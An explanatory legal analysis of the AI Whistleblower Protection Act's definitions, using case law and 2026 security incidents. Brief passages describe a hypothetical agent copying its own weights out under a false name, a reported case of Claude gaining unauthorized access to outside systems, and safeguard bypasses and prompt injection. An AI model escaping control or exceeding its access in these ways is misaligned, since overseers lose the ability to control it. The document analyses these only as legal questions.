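# What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act counts as an AI security vulnerability and an AI violation

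## How the bill works and why its definitions decide who is protected

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in Congress that would forbid employers to punish workers who report certain dangers, security lapses and violations of law related to artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as co-sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House companion, H.R. 3460, the same day, with the same wording in all three sections. Neither version appears to have left committee as of December 2026, though Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection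 Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Private employment in nearly every US state is "at will", which means that unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none. Whistleblower laws make exceptions to that rule, and Congress has mostly written them one sector at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces these laws from nuclear energy in 1978 to federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Each law covers reports on particular subjects, and a worker whose report falls outside them is still an at-will employee, even if the report is accurate.

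Whether the law protects a whistleblower can depend on the subject of the report. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked at a Baltimore research unit of Parexel, a publicly traded company that tests drugs for their manufacturers. By their account, they told managers in 2006 that colleagues were entering false times in trial records, and Parexel dismissed both within five months. They complained under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law that Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed. It protects workers who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, or fraud against shareholders. False clinical data does not clearly fall into any of these categories, and an administrative law judge threw the complaints out. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board revived them in *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011).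 By then, nobody had ruled on whether the company had retaliated.

### Why most whistleblower laws miss AI safety warnings

Most of these laws protect reports of illegality, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. An engineer who believes that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and that the company plans to release it anyway, may be unable to name a statute that the release would break. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 does cover reports of danger, but only from federal employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as an exception. In mid-2025, before California passed its own AI law, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) called the state's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, but that statute also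 covered only reports of legal violations.

Thirteen current and former AI company employees made this complaint publicly on June 4, 2024, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. A few weeks earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticize the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the agreements. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

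The letter made four requests of the companies, which went further than the bill does. The signatories wanted an end to non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, and a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed. Grassley's office cited the 2024 protest when it promoted the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate Judiciary Committee release. The bill would protect some reports of danger that involve no breach of law, and it would void any contract in which a worker signs away the new rights, but it has no provision matching the request about going public.

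### What the two working sections do

Section 2 of the bill defines its terms, and section 3 contains the prohibition and the procedure for enforcing it. Under section 3, an employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against a "covered individual" because of lawful reporting. Covered individuals are current and former employees and independent contractors. An employer is practically anyone in commerce who pays for work, so the ban would apply to a hospital that buys a diagnostic system as well as the company that built it.

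To be protected, a worker must also report to the right person. Under section 3, that can be someone outside the company: the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it can be a supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate the problem, stop it or take other action. Testifying in an official investigation, or helping with one, also counts. Lawyers call these protected disclosures, and the bill would bar employers from punishing workers for making them.

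The Sarbanes-Oxley list of recipients, which the Board reproduced in *Sylvester*, is similar to the bill's but narrower in two places. It requires a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, while the bill omits that word, so a report to a state attorney general would seem to qualify. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires that a colleague who receives the report actually have authority to act, while the bill requires only a reasonable belief that the colleague does.

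Journalists, watchdog groups and the public are on neither list. Bullock and Arnold defend the narrow list because a looser law might let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. But an engineer who tried the listed channels without result and then took a well-founded warning to a newspaper could still be fired for it, unless another law protected them.

If the recipient is on the list, protection turns on the content of the report, and there the bill offers two headings. An "AI security vulnerability" is "any failure or lapse in security" that could let advanced AI fall into someone's hands by theft or other means. An "AI violation" has two branches. The federal-law branch, section 2(2)(A), covers any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it. The danger branch, section 2(2)(B), covers "any failure to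 appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A report that fits one of these needs no other. Each depends in turn on further definitions:

| Term | What it covers | Terms it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI security vulnerability | A lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | Emerging artificial intelligence technology, and through it artificial system |
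| AI violation, federal-law branch | A breach of federal law connected with AI | Artificial intelligence |
| AI violation, danger branch | A failure to respond appropriately to a serious AI danger | Artificial intelligence |
| Artificial intelligence | Five kinds of system or technique | Artificial system, in four of the five |
| Artificial system | Software and tools that run on machine learning or other AI, minus some common products | Artificial intelligence |

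The definitions in the last two rows are circular, because four of the five kinds of artificial intelligence are artificial systems, and an artificial system is one that uses artificial intelligence. A court can avoid this circularity in nearly every case that matters today by relying on the phrase "machine learning algorithms" in the definition of artificial system.

### Reasonable belief

Section 3 covers information about an actual vulnerability or violation, and also information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes constitutes" one, since workers deciding whether to speak up seldom have all the facts. The bill does not define reasonable belief, but judges interpreting the same words in older laws have required both that the worker actually held the belief and that a reasonable person could have shared it. In *Michael Gale v. U.S. Department of Labor*, a 2010 decision, the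 federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit noted that every other appeals court to consider the question under Sarbanes-Oxley had required both.

The requirement that the belief be sincere excludes a worker who invents a danger to gain leverage in a pay dispute. This requirement may exclude fewer people under the bill than under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects only reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The bill's literal wording would also protect a worker who reported a real violation without believing the report, because information about an actual violation qualifies by itself.

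Most of the litigation concerns the objective half of the reasonable-belief test, and there are two main views of whose reasonableness counts. In *Sylvester* the Board asked what a reasonable person would believe in the same circumstances and "with the same training and experience" as the worker, so experts are held to a higher standard. The Board cited a case in which a court excused a worker of limited education for trusting the employer's assurances, and remarked that a legal expert might have faced a higher standard. Applied to AI, a security engineer who reported an exposed server would be judged by what other security engineers would reasonably believe, while an office manager who reported the same server would not.

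The Board also ruled that workers who hold a reasonable belief are protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The violation need not have happened yet, as long as the worker has factual grounds to think it likely. The worker also does not have to explain to management why the belief is reasonable. Whether a belief is reasonable usually depends on the facts, so the Board thought judges should rarely decide the question before a hearing.

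The other account comes from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that long heard nearly all cases under the Whistleblower Protection Act. John White was a civilian education specialist at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he criticized new quality standards for the colleges that taught on the base as burdensome and badly introduced, and his superiors moved him to another post for 120 days. He argued that he had exposed gross mismanagement. The board that hears federal employees' appeals agreed, because he knew the facts and colleagues in similar positions shared his view. In *Lachance v. White* (1999) the Federal Circuit reversed. It held that the test was whether "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" could reasonably conclude that the government's actions showed gross mismanagement. This observer has the facts the employee knew and those the employee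 could readily have found out. The court sent the case back, and in 2004 it upheld the dismissal of White's claim because he lacked a reasonable belief.

The two tests will often lead to the same result, but they could differ when a whole safety team shares a belief. Under *Sylvester*, the agreement of colleagues with the same training is close to direct evidence of what a reasonable person with that training would think. Under *Lachance*, their agreement has some relevance but is not enough to prove the claim, and the court also expected the board to consider personal bias and self-interest. An employer could argue that people who chose to work on AI safety are inclined to see hazards, and that an observer without that inclination would want more evidence.

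It is unsettled which test would govern the bill, because the bill draws on both traditions. Complaints would go first to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedural statute that also sets the burdens of proof for Sarbanes-Oxley cases, which favors *Sylvester*. But the phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, so an employer defending a danger case would have reason to cite the court that has interpreted it most. *Sylvester* seems the more likely starting point. Either way, the presumption in *Lachance* that public officers do their duty properly should not carry over, because private companies are not entitled to it.

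A worker can be wrong about the facts or the law and still be protected, as long as the belief was reasonable. But the worker must believe that the conduct amounts to an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation, not merely that it was careless or unethical. Luskin wants Congress to add failures to follow a company's own safety protocols to the definitions, citing reports that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 model. As the bill stands, reporting a broken internal rule would be protected only if the worker could reasonably connect it to a violation of federal law, a danger or a security lapse.

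### What counts as artificial intelligence

Section 2(3) lists five things that "artificial intelligence" includes, and a technology need match only one:

- systems that work in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that improve by learning from data
- systems that solve tasks requiring humanlike perception, planning, communication and so on
- systems designed to think or act like a human, neural networks among them
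- "a set of techniques, including machine learning," for approximating a cognitive task
- systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots

The list closely follows a definition that Congress enacted in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The executive branch's AI rules draw on the same definition, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) interprets it broadly. In its memo on agencies' use of AI, OMB says that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify", according to *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, concluded that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system". A program that screens job applicants or flags suspicious payments would qualify as easily as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models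 of its time. The definition of AI security vulnerability is narrower, because it covers only technology near the state of the art.

Section 2(4)(B) narrows the bill's protection by excluding from "artificial system" any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The bill gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples. This wording comes from rules on what federal agencies buy. Federal News Network's *OMB's new memo details new requirements for buying AI technology* quotes almost the same language from an earlier purchasing memo. The bill still refers to an "agency business process", even though it covers private employers. The exclusion presumably saves purchasing officers paperwork over ordinary office software, but in a whistleblower law it could leave someone who is fired for reporting a problem with such a product without protection.

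The bill's exclusion for common commercial products with embedded AI probably would not cover a mass-market chatbot. The best available guide is the test OMB gave agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Agencies are to check whether the public can widely buy or use a product and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A chatbot is widely available but has no substantial purpose other than AI. OMB adds that even word processing software would probably lose the exclusion if people used it primarily for its AI functions. The bill's text supports the same conclusion, since a chatbot is not a product with AI embedded in it the way a map application is. OMB's guidance would not bind a court or the Labor Department in a whistleblower case, but an employer would have a hard time arguing that a chatbot is the same kind of product as a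 word processor.

The difficult cases are products that began as ordinary software and have gradually added AI, such as an office suite with a writing assistant or a search engine that composes answers. A worker could distinguish the product from the AI system inside it. The suite might be a common commercial product, but the language model behind the assistant is a separate system, and a report about the model's behavior need not be a report about the suite.

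The exclusion is part of the definition of "artificial system", a term that the "set of techniques" entry in section 2(3)(D) does not use. Read literally, that entry would make the machine learning inside a word processor artificial intelligence, even though the word processor is not an artificial system. Both branches of AI violation refer to "artificial intelligence", so a worker could report a breach of federal law in the use of those techniques despite the exclusion.

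An employer would answer that this reading gives the exclusion no effect, and courts dislike such readings. The exclusion would still limit AI security vulnerabilities, because the definition of the advanced technology they concern uses "artificial system", but it would have almost no effect on AI violations. The drafters seem unlikely to have wanted that, and a court might confine section 2(3)(D) to the techniques themselves, as when researchers develop a new training method. However, the drafters introduced the five entries with "includes" rather than "means", so the list may not be complete. A worker who misread these definitions could still argue that their belief was reasonable, because whether a product counts as artificial intelligence is part of whether the conduct "constitutes" an AI violation, and few engineers would read section 2(4)(B) as closely as a judge.

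## AI security vulnerability: lapses that could let advanced AI be acquired

Under section 2(1) of the U.S. Senate bill, an AI security vulnerability is a security failure or lapse that might let someone obtain advanced AI by theft or other means. A worker does not have to show that anyone was harmed, that the employer broke a law or that anything was stolen. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill's main limit is that the AI at risk must be at or near the state of the art.

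### The wording of the definition

Because the definition covers "any" failure or lapse, even a small one can qualify. The danger branch of AI violation requires a danger to be serious, but section 2(1) sets no such requirement for a lapse. A missing encryption setting, a door that does not lock or an account that stays open after a contractor leaves could be enough. The definition also does not specify whose security has to fail, so a technician at a cloud company who reported that it had left a customer's model exposed would have protection against the cloud company.

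It is less clear whether a weak security plan counts when everyone is following it. "Lapse" suggests a departure from some standard, while "failure" can also mean that the security is inadequate. Since the drafters used both words, a court might decide that an inadequate plan is a failure. An employer would object that no company can keep out every foreign intelligence service, so on that reading every AI company would always have a reportable vulnerability. A worker would have a stronger case reporting a particular gap than criticizing the whole plan.

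The best-known internal complaint about weight security was a general one. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he wrote an internal memo warning that its protections against foreign theft of model weights were "egregiously insufficient". This sequence does not prove that the memo caused his dismissal. Under the bill, he would have had to show that it was a contributing factor, and OpenAI could have argued that he had described a disagreement about standards rather than a lapse.

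The phrase "could potentially allow" expresses possibility twice, which sets a low bar. The worker does not need to identify an attacker or estimate how likely a theft is, but there must be some route from the lapse to the AI. A lost laptop would not qualify if it held nothing that could help someone acquire the AI. The reasonable-belief rule lowers the bar further, because the worker can be wrong about the lapse or the route. Employers may complain that this makes nearly every phishing email at an AI company reportable. A judge would probably want at least an outline of the route, even though *Sylvester* did not require workers to explain their reasoning to management.

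An employer might also try to exploit the wording of section 3, which protects mistaken reports about "conduct" that the worker reasonably believes is a vulnerability. A software flaw is arguably not conduct, so if an engineer misread a configuration file and reported a hole that did not exist, the employer could say that the report described neither a real vulnerability nor conduct. The engineer could answer that relying on apparently broken software to protect valuable files is conduct. That answer should usually work, since Congress would have little reason to exclude mistakes about software when it protects mistakes about what people did.

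The lapse must also be one that could let the AI be "acquired by a person". Federal statutes generally use "person" for companies as well as individuals, and the words "including a foreign entity" clearly cover foreign companies and probably cover foreign governments too. The person can also be an insider, such as an employee who takes home a copy of a model that they may use only at work. Someone who logs in with a stolen password and asks a chatbot questions has used the model but not acquired it, so a report about stolen customer passwords would ordinarily fall outside the definition.

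The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, paraphrases the last phrase of the definition as "theft or other illicit means" and describes the acquisition as "unauthorized". Neither "illicit" nor "unauthorized" appears in the bill. The difference would matter if a company published a model's weights by mistake and a stranger downloaded them. The stranger may have done nothing illicit, but would have acquired the model by "other means" because of a security failure, so the bill would protect a worker who reported the failure.

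### Why model weights matter

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights of a leading model and enough computing power can run it without paying for the training or being monitored by the developer. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards. A theft of weights is very hard to undo because the company can't cancel a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password. Congress might therefore want to protect people who warn of a security lapse before anything is stolen.

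Public evidence is stronger for attempts to obtain AI companies' secrets than for the theft of a leading model's weights. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the indictment of Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google, allegedly while he was secretly working for two companies in China. After an arrest at OpenAI in October 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American companies' AI technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

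Other proposals in Congress also treat theft as a serious risk. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed in July by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would set up a federal board to develop, among other things, ways for AI companies to measure the risk from staff with access to AI systems. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June by Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, would let companies cooperate on certain AI security risks, including unauthorized copying of "model weights, parameters, or other nonpublic model information", without breaching antitrust law.

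### Do weights, code and research secrets count?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention model weights. It covers lapses that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology", which must be an "artificial system", essentially software that runs on machine learning. A file of weights does nothing until other software loads it, so an employer could argue that someone who copies the file has acquired only part of a system.

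This argument is weak, because the definition requires only that the lapse could potentially allow someone to acquire the system. The software needed to run a model is much easier to obtain than the weights, so a lapse that exposes the weights could also let someone acquire the system.

Training code, the software that produces a model, is a less clear case. Someone who stole the code would still need data, time and a lot of computing power to produce a comparable model. But the code may be an artificial system, because the bill's definition includes software whose main purpose is developing AI. The worker would then have to argue that the code matches the state of the art in "complexity", one of the bill's three measures.

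Research secrets fit the Act's wording least well. An unpublished training method, or the knowledge that a promising idea failed, is neither software nor a data system. "A set of techniques" can count as artificial intelligence under section 2(3)(D), but the definition of emerging technology does not use that term. Bullock and Arnold describe the bill as protecting reports of lapses that could let bad actors steal "model weights or algorithmic secrets". They are right about weights, but a whistleblower who reported that only secrets were exposed would also have to argue that someone could use them to obtain the system. Latta's phrase "other nonpublic model information" would cover much of this material directly.

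### How close to the state of the art?

The technology must also be at least "comparable" to what is "generally considered state-of-the-art" at the time in at least one of performance, complexity or autonomy. The definition includes systems that exceed the state of the art, so an unreleased model that is better than anything on the market qualifies. The definition is not limited to general-purpose models. A program that predicts protein structures better than any other might qualify on its performance in that field, though an employer would argue that Congress meant the leading general models.

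The bill does not define "comparable", and much could depend on how the word is interpreted. For example, if the best model scored 170 on an index combining many benchmark tests, a rival company's best scored 165, and the top score had been rising by 15 points a year, the rival would be about four months behind. If one of the rival's engineers reported that its model's weights were exposed, the company would struggle to argue that a model so close to the lead was not comparable to the state of the art.

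A model that scored 140 on the same index, two years behind the lead, would be harder to classify. If its developer had advertised it as the best available for one kind of work, such as writing software, an engineer who reported a lapse could cite that advertisement, and the bill does not require a system to be state-of-the-art at everything. If the model had no such strength, the engineer would have a much weaker case for calling it comparable.

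The reasonable-belief rule can protect a worker who misjudges where a model ranks. It should help most with models in the middle of the range, where experts would disagree. It would help less with a model several generations old, since an engineer at an AI company would be expected to know that more advanced models exist.

The bill compares the model with the state of the art "as of the time of the AI security vulnerability", not at the time of the report. If a worker discovers in December that the company's best model was exposed in January, the report would qualify even if better models had appeared since. If the lapse lasted from January to December, the worker could rely on how the model compared on the first day. But if a company moved an old model to a poorly protected archive after better models had replaced it, the report would not qualify, however much damage the old model could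 still do.

### Weights on a shared server

The clearest case for protection is an engineer who finds the weights of the company's newest model, unencrypted, on a server that several hundred employees and contractors can reach. The missing encryption and the open access are security failures, and any of those people could copy the file. Background checks and confidentiality agreements for everyone with access would make a theft less likely, but the lapse would still count because the definition requires only that a theft be possible.

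If the file turned out to be an old or very small model, there would be no actual vulnerability, but the engineer would still have protection if the file's name and location would have led similarly trained engineers to the same conclusion.

Section 3 protects only a "lawful act" done in providing information, so how an engineer gathers evidence could matter more than whether the report is right. An engineer who copied the weights to a personal drive to prove that it was possible might be committing the theft that the report warned about. Describing the access settings would make the same point with much less legal risk.

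### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through a technique called distillation. The competitor sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model, with different weights, to give similar ones. An employer would say that nobody had acquired the original, because it never left the company's servers.

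A worker could respond that the definition does not require anyone to acquire the original. Emerging technology means "any artificial system" near the state of the art, so if the copy is good enough, the competitor has acquired such a system by "other means". This reading is plausible, but it stretches "acquired", which more naturally describes getting something that already exists. The argument fails if the copy is much weaker than the original.

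Another obstacle is that a public interface is meant to answer questions. A report that customers could in theory distill the model describes an ordinary business risk, not a lapse. A report that the company had switched off its detection tools while thousands of fake accounts were harvesting answers would be much stronger. Because the law on this point would be new and the two readings are close, an engineer who made the second report would have a good argument for reasonable belief.

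Latta's amendment lists "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities" as a separate risk. An employer might cite this as evidence that Congress names distillation when it wants to cover it, but the argument would be weak because a different member wrote the amendment a year later for a different purpose. The amendment does show how easily the whistleblower bill's sponsors could settle whether their bill covers distillation.

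### Deliberate release of weights

The definition does not cover a company's deliberate release of a model's weights in itself, even if an employee believes the decision is reckless. The release lets everyone acquire the model by "other means", but it is not a failure of security, because the company chose to remove the barrier. The reasonable-belief rule would add little, since it is difficult to mistake an approved and announced decision for a lapse. An employee who feared what strangers would do with the model would have to rely on the danger branch.

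A lapse can still happen during a planned release. A company might promise weights only to vetted researchers and then fail to vet them, or accidentally include files from a stronger, unreleased model. A report of either mistake would qualify if the exposed model was near the state of the art. An employee who reasonably believed that a colleague had published the weights without permission would also be protected for reporting it, even if an executive had approved the release.

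### A model that copies itself out

Suppose a model working as an agent copies its own weights to a computer outside the company. The model is not a "person" under ordinary federal law, so it cannot be the one who acquires the technology. The owner of the outside computer might count as acquiring it, even without knowing the file was there. If the model had rented the computer from a cloud company under a false name, that company would physically hold the weights, but it would be odd to say it had acquired them.

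In practice the worker can often avoid this question. Network controls loose enough for a model to send its weights out are probably loose enough for a dishonest employee or an intruder to do the same. A report about the controls would qualify because a person could exploit them. A report saying only that the model had tried to escape would be much less certain to qualify, although an engineer could reasonably believe that the attempt had revealed a security gap.

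An AI system can also break out of its limits without anyone acquiring its weights. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing, according to CBS News in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company later found a fourth case. These were security failures in any ordinary sense, but nobody acquired the model. An employee who reported such an incident would need to rely on the federal-law branch or the danger branch, unless the same weakness also exposed the weights.

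### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice, one of the company's engineers had appeared near the room on several dates, though he wasn't authorized to use it. Federal agents arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026).

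ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when the device was placed there. An unguarded room that an unauthorized employee could enter is a lapse in security, but the recorder could capture only conversation. Executives often discussed proprietary research and product plans there, which are secrets, not an artificial system. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. On those facts, the device alone probably falls outside the definition, unless someone in the room had discussed passwords or other details that could be used to acquire the model.

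Later allegations could change the analysis. Prosecutors say the engineer also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). If he had been able to upload a leading model's code or weights, the lapse would come much closer to meeting the definition. *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (CBS News, 2026) also reports alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family. A foreign buyer would make the case more serious, but the definition covers acquisition by any person.

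A colleague who had noticed the engineer near the room in September and reported it could not have known what he wanted. The reasonable-belief rule was designed for cases like this. Engineers at AI companies may have access to valuable systems, so a colleague could reasonably suspect that someone entering forbidden rooms was also trying to take the technology.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

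In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The agents reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages, as AiSeek reported in *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that nobody had reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

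The weakness could be an AI security vulnerability even though the intruders did not reach the weights, because the definition covers lapses that "could potentially" lead to them. Whether it was depends on how well Anthropic separates its business systems from the systems that hold its models. If a password in a Slack message, for example, would have given the intruders access to the weights, the weakness qualifies. Otherwise, it was an ordinary data breach, and a report about it would need another basis for protection.

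Few employees would know which of these was true, so the reasonable-belief rule would probably decide the case. A recruiter who saw intruders reading internal messages could reasonably believe the models were at risk too. A security engineer who knew that the weights were on a separate network could not, at least under the test in *Sylvester*, which considers a worker's training and experience. The engineer might therefore have less protection under this heading than the recruiter, despite understanding the breach better.

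The bill would not protect Cathedral's researchers against Anthropic, because they did not work there. It would protect an employee of the company that made the third-party software against that company for reporting the flaw, if the flaw could have exposed the models. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend extending the bill to people given access to a company's systems under a written agreement, such as outside evaluators. This would help invited testers but not necessarily researchers who break in uninvited.

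### Security flaws that the term leaves out

Most security engineers use "vulnerability" more broadly than the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does. They look for weaknesses in a system's confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody can tamper with the system) and availability (the system keeps working). Warner's 2026 bill covers all three. It defines an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to undermine any of them without authorization. Its examples include poisoned training data, model theft, and attacks that get around a model's safety, alignment or access controls. The Secure A.I. Act of 2024 contained nearly the same definition.

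Under section 2(1) of the whistleblower bill, a security lapse counts as an AI security vulnerability only if it could let someone acquire the AI itself. An engineer might discover that a few sentences of text can get a model to help with a cyberattack, or that instructions hidden on a web page can take over an AI agent. Neither discovery qualifies, because neither flaw lets anyone acquire the model. A leak of users' private conversations would not qualify either.

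The whistleblower bill is broader than Warner's in another respect, because it covers any lapse that could expose the model, wherever it occurs. Warner's definition requires a weakness "in an artificial intelligence system", which would not obviously include an unlocked server room or a careless contractor. Neither definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control without an outsider's involvement. Latta's amendment does, since it includes the potential for AI to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.

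The bill defines "AI security vulnerability" narrowly, which could mislead the people it is meant to protect. An engineer who found a way around a model's safeguards might call it an AI security vulnerability, report it to a member of Congress and expect protection. If the company fired the engineer, it would point out that section 2(1) covers only lapses that could let advanced AI be acquired. The engineer could reply that other engineers with the same training would have used the term the same way, and that a reasonable mistake about the law does not forfeit protection. A judge might accept this, but might also hold that a belief is not reasonable if it ignores the bill's own definition. The engineer would be safer describing the flaw as a danger to the public or to national security, and explaining how the company had failed to deal with it.

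## AI violation, first branch: breaches of federal law

A report that does not fit the definition of AI security vulnerability may still qualify if the conduct broke a federal law. Section 2(2)(A) of the U.S. Senate bill covers any breach of a federal statute, rule or regulation that is "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The violation does not have to be serious or put anyone in danger, and the AI does not have to be advanced. A bank employee who reported that the bank's AI loan-screening software broke fair-lending law would qualify as easily as a researcher who reported a violation at a leading AI company.

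The definition also does not specify who must have broken the law. If a customer uses a company's model to defraud people, an employee who reports the customer to the FBI is reporting a federal violation committed through the use of AI. The company could not lawfully fire the employee for the report.

### "Related to" and "committed during"

The words "related to" cover violations that have something to do with AI, such as lying to customers about what a model can do. The words "committed during" seem to concern only timing. A company that underpays its cafeteria staff while its engineers are training a model has broken wage law during the development of AI, even though the breach has nothing to do with AI.

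On that wide reading, the branch would cover nearly every federal offense at an AI company, including tax evasion. It would also apply far beyond AI companies, because it covers the "use" of AI. A restaurant chain that schedules shifts with machine-learning software is using AI all day, so any wage or tax violation there would happen during that use.

The text supports the wide reading. If a violation committed during AI development also had to concern AI, "related to" would already cover it, and "committed during" would add nothing. The drafters also wrote "any violation". The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, has opposed narrow readings of whistleblower law before. Gitau and colleagues recount that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the original Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision, protested after the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints,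 many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress widened that law in 2010. But the dispute was about which workers the law covered, not which subjects, so it is weak evidence of what Grassley meant here.

An employer would reply that the bill's term is "AI violation". On the wide reading, two words would create something close to a general whistleblower law for private employment, which Congress has so far avoided. Courts are reluctant to find such a large change in such a small phrase. The wide reading would also have odd results, since a cook fired for reporting unpaid overtime would have a claim under an AI law if the restaurant used scheduling software, but not if the manager wrote the schedule by hand.

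A court could avoid both problems by reading "during" as "in the course of". The violation would then have to be part of the AI work, but not necessarily about AI. Underpaying contractors who label training data would count, because labeling data is part of developing a model, but underpaying cafeteria staff would not. This reading also gives each phrase a purpose, since "related to" would cover lies about a finished model and "committed during" would cover offenses committed while making it. Courts seem most likely to read the phrase this way. The choice of reading will rarely matter for reports about safety, because those violations would usually be related to AI anyway.

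### Deceptive claims about safety

A safety researcher's main difficulty is finding a federal law that the company has broken. One candidate is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC generally considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices.

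Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot blocks requests for help with weapons, but its own testers get past the block in most attempts. A tester who reported this would be reporting a likely violation of section 5. If the company had made no claims about weapons, the same test results would be much harder to bring under the law. The ban on unfair practices does not require a false claim, but it does require substantial harm to consumers, and the victims of a misused model may not be its consumers. Section 5 is therefore less useful to staff at companies that promise little about safety.

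### Securities fraud

A company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly deceives investors about something important to their decisions. For example, it might tell investors that a new model passed its safety tests when the head of testing had reported that it failed. The ban covers private companies raising money as well as companies listed on a stock exchange.

Securities and Exchange Commission rules also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. If executives made that determination and then missed the deadline, an employee who knew this could report a breach of the rule without having to show fraud.

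Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees of public companies who make such reports, so the bill would add the most protection for workers at private AI developers. But securities law concerns harm to investors, so a company may not have to tell them about a danger that would fall mainly on the public and have little effect on the company's value.

### Export controls and the action against Anthropic

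Federal export rules restrict what American companies may send abroad, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used these rules against Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities.

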